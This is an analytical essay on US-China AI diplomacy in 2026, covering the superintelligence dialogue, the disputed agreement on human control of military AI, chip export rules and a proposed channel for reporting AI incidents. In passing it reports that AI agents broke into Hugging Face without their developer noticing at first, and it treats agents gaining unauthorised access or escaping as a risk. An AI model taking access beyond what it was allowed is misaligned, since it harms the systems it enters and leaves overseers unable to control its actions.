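The difference between the American and Chinese dates is trivial. The American date comes from Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026), and the Chinese one from Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), which calls the November meeting "the next round".

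A larger difference emerged afterwards, over global rules for AI. On 28 September, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said that China was willing to keep talking to the United States but that the United Nations should have the central role in governing AI, Xinhua's Japanese service reported. In Shenzhen two months later, Trump said that the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of superintelligence, according to VOA, the American government's international broadcaster. Beijing may regard the bilateral talks as a step towards wider rules, while Washington may prefer them because they do not lead to such rules. This disagreement will become a misreading only if either side forgets that the other holds a different view.

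### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Bessent said at a dinner in New York on 10 November that the United States would use that month's Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) summit in Shenzhen to consult China about superintelligence. Phoenix TV's *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026) reports that he hoped for a channel for risk warnings and an exchange of testing norms. His remarks in the Russian state agency Sputnik suggest that the channel the presidents had agreed on in September was still being set up. According to ChinaTechNews' *US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent on AI race with China* (2026), he warned that the two countries' interests "will not always coincide", and the plans he described did not commit either side to slow down.

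Trump and Xi met on 19 November. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes", as The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) reports. He called this one of the main achievements of the president's trip. According to Xinhua, quoted in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should prevent security risks from AI and "ensure that AI remains under human control".

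Bessent was describing an agreement about armies, while Xinhua was describing a proposal by Xi about AI in general, which covers weapons only by implication. According to VOA, no written statement released after the talks contained the military agreement. *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* (2026), on the Czech site Centrum.cz, notes that the Chinese Foreign Ministry's account mentions no specific limits on military systems.

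The presidents may have made the agreement orally, and Beijing may have preferred not to publish it, perhaps because the People's Liberation Army had not approved the wording. Or Xi may have used his standard phrase about human control, and the Americans may have taken it as a promise about weapons. It is also possible that Trump proposed the military rule, Xi said something polite, and Bessent reported a consensus. Something similar may have happened in September over the term "super intelligence".

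Even Bessent's version is unclear. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations, a much weaker rule. Warships of both countries carry guns that can shoot down an incoming missile automatically, because a human would be too slow. Firing them this way would break the first rule but probably not the second. Centrum.cz asks whether a commander would have to approve each strike or only the whole operation. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

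The vagueness could cause a dispute later. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the Chinese military wants AI to make decisions faster than its enemies. If American intelligence one day reports that Chinese drones are choosing their own targets, officials who remember Bessent's interview may accuse Beijing of breaking a promise that Beijing doesn't believe it made. The Lima agreement is less likely to cause such a dispute because its central sentence was written down. Publishing one sentence on military AI, with the same meaning in both languages, would do more to prevent the misunderstanding than holding another summit.

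### The chip rule of 16 November

Three days before the presidents met, the Commerce Department tightened its limits on advanced chips. The new rule also covers data centres outside China where Chinese companies rent computing power, according to The Straits Times. Chinese observers could easily have concluded that Washington was talking about safety while cutting off China's access to computing power.

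The timing has another explanation. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* (2026) describes the rule as a response to allegations that restricted Nvidia chips had reached China through Megaspeed, a Singaporean data centre operator with a personal connection to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. A scandal of that size would have led to new rules even without a summit approaching. But it explains only part of what the rule does. Smuggling was already illegal, but the rule also ends the renting of chips abroad, which had largely been legal. That takes computing power from ordinary Chinese companies too.

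On the day of the summit, Beijing complained through a different ministry. A Commerce Ministry spokesperson said that China "firmly opposes" a series of recent American restrictions, but did not name the chip rule, according to Global Times' *China, US maintain trade communication at all levels* (2026). He also wanted to resolve such concerns through the new bilateral trade council, which had first met six days earlier. In Geneva, by contrast, the chip controls had dominated the talks. It may help Beijing to have somewhere else to raise them, though both presidents also had other reasons for wanting a successful summit.

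The restraint did not last long. On 24 November the Chinese business magazine Caixin reported that Washington had put Megaspeed and several other companies in Southeast Asia, one of them linked to Alibaba, on its export blacklist. On 4 December Guo said that "the creation of a 'technological iron curtain'" was unpopular.

### The round reported for 27 November

The Taiwanese outlet United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next AI round for 27 November. It seems to be the only outlet that gave that date, the day after Thanksgiving, when few American officials are at work. Three days beforehand, Caixin still said only that the round was due in November.

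News searches in English and Chinese up to 4 December found no report that the November round had taken place, been postponed or been cancelled. The silence is mild evidence that it did not happen, since China's Commerce Ministry took only four days to announce the Manhattan talks. But lower-ranking officials could have met without publicity. Bessent had planned to raise the subject in Shenzhen, so the two governments may also have counted their exchange there as the November round. In any case, there is no public result by which to judge the dialogue.

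Trump and Xi were due to hold their fourth meeting since May at the G20 summit in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to the AP report in Dnews' *Ο Τραμπ δεν αναμένει τον Πούτιν στη Σύνοδο των G20 στη Φλόριντα* (2026). On 1 December Elbridge Colby, the Pentagon's head of policy, said that the United States was "not pursuing the strangulation of China", which is about as direct a denial of containment as Beijing could expect. But according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), he also insisted on a favourable balance of power in the Indo-Pacific, which a Chinese listener may not see as much different from containment.

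The military talks give some idea of how slowly an AI channel could develop. The two armed forces have working groups on crisis communication and on unsafe encounters at sea, both of which met in November. They have also been negotiating a memorandum on preventing accidents. The Korea Times attributes the slow progress to differing views within the American administration. A Chinese official who sees only the delay may conclude that Washington lacks interest.

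### What an incident channel could correct

The channel is meant to keep either government from mistaking an accident for an attack. The governments would first have to decide which accidents it covers. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that one likely trigger was an autonomous agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious physical or economic harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shuts down a hospital.

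A break-in like the one at Hugging Face would meet Triolo's threshold but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold gives officials practice in using the channel before a crisis. It also makes each government reveal more about its companies' failures. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, depending on how well both sides protect what they learn from it.

A government can't report an incident it doesn't know about. OpenAI did not at first realise that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, so Washington would have had nothing to report for several days. Triolo says both countries would first need rules that make large AI companies report serious incidents to their own governments. China already has such rules for serious cybersecurity incidents. California's frontier AI law requires developers to report critical safety incidents, but only to a state office that has no channel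 to Beijing.

A channel can also make an unreported accident more alarming. Suppose, using invented numbers, that of every 100 break-ins by one country's AI agents, 70 are accidents and 30 are attacks. The government responsible promptly reports 80 percent of the accidents. It also reports 20 percent of the attacks, falsely calling them accidents. The other government receives 62 warnings, of which 56 are true, so a warning lowers the chance that it is facing an attack from 30 percent to about 10 percent. But 24 of the 38 break-ins without a warning are attacks, so a government that receives no warning should raise its estimate from 30 to 63 percent.

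Once the channel exists, each government may read meaning into the other's silence about an accident, which it would have had no reason to do before. A company that waits a week before telling its own government may therefore make its accident look like an act of state. This is a strong reason to settle the domestic reporting rules before anyone relies on the channel.

A crisis channel also works only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after an American fighter shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, told VOA that an incident affecting nuclear command systems should quickly reach both leaders. Lesser incidents could go to technical staff, who have less reason to use silence as a political signal.

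### Words, tests and unofficial talks

A shared vocabulary would deal with misreadings that arise before anything goes wrong. Li Yan of CICIR and a commentary from China Economic Net, a state-run site, both call for dialogue to reduce misjudgement. But the commentary lists the risks of AI as false information, privacy leaks, biased algorithms and malicious misuse, while Bessent's audience in New York would probably have thought of pathogens and escaped AI agents. If officials from the two countries agree to discuss "serious AI risks", each side could have different risks in mind and wait for the other to raise them.

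The glossary by Brookings and Tsinghua's CISS could serve as a model. The two sides need only a few terms for the incident channel, such as "autonomous agent", "unauthorised access" and "loss of control". Each term would need an example, because a definition that contains *anquan* would still be ambiguous in English. Better definitions would not change anyone's priorities. Chinese officials who regard political rumours as a danger will still do so after Americans understand *anquan*.

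Exchanging methods for testing models would help correct another assumption, that the other side isn't testing at all. Bessent has asked for such exchanges, and they are central to what Sheehan calls "AI safety in parallel". Sheehan admits that learning to test for a dangerous ability can be close to learning how to build it. His rule of thumb is that if a technique makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable, Americans should want even an adversary to use it. Where the details are too sensitive, the two sides could discuss their general approach to testing instead.

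A company may know how to run a test without being required to do so. Gilad Abiri, writing in Caixin, calls the incident channel a good first step but says it works only after something has gone wrong. He wants the next talks to cover what developers must do before they release a powerful system. American and Chinese officials would learn more about each other from that discussion than from an exchange of principles, because companies must spend time and money to meet a release requirement.

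Unofficial talks can go further into such subjects because nobody in the room is committing a government. *When Trump and Xi meet they will discuss AI* (Ruwitch, 2026) describes an informal network of these dialogues at universities and think tanks, whose participants discuss the dangers of AI and possible ways forward. The dialogues are good at correcting the belief that nobody on the other side is worried, but they can also create false expectations. An American who has spent two days with worried Chinese scientists may expect Chinese diplomats to be worried too. A similar assumption may be why the American delegation went to Geneva with high hopes. Participants would help their governments more by reporting what the other side's officials are likely to reject, as well as what its scientists believe.

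### Safety in parallel, and the objection about trust

Sheehan expects each country to act on safety for its own reasons, so he treats any binding agreement as a bonus. The two governments would use the talks to pass on warnings, share good practice and see what the other was doing. This would correct the belief that safety is a favour to the rival, since a Chinese laboratory that prevents its agents from escaping protects Chinese hospitals first.

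He insists that China must not use the talks to offer more safety in return for more chips. If that is all Chinese officials want, he thinks the Americans should walk away. The rule is sensible because a government that does safety work only as a concession will do it half-heartedly, but an American could apply the rule too eagerly. The Chinese delegates in Geneva complained about chip controls, which is different from offering to trade safety for chips. Walking out over a complaint would confirm the suspicion that Washington wants to discuss only the risks that suit it.

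David Sacks, the investor whom Trump chose in December 2024 to guide his AI policy, has objected that the United States can neither trust nor verify China's promises about AI. His worry has a precedent in 2015, when Obama and Xi promised that their governments would not hack companies to steal trade secrets for commercial gain. Security firms recorded fewer Chinese break-ins for a time, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By 2018, American officials were saying that China had broken its promise.

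Sheehan replies that the talks don't depend on trust. He wants them to build confidence that the other side understands the risks, not that its intentions are good. Chow reports the argument that talks would give Washington insight into China. This may persuade Sacks's allies, but it also gives Beijing a reason to send diplomats who know little.

The reply works well for exchanges of information but badly for promises of restraint. If a Chinese official explains a method for detecting deception in a model, American engineers can test whether it works, whatever the official's motives. A promise to slow down is useful only if it is kept, so the objection still applies fully until inspection improves. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most the relationship allows.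 He argues that China is close enough behind the United States to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. Even so, he thinks dialogue could help both governments understand the risks.

The objection also has less force against the incident channel than against the Shenzhen agreement. No one outside the Chinese army can see whether a human approved a strike, but the victim of a break-in can often detect it. If Chinese agents enter an American hospital's network, the hospital can compare its own records with what Beijing says. Those records may not show who sent the agents or why, but they would reveal if a warning had left out half of what happened.
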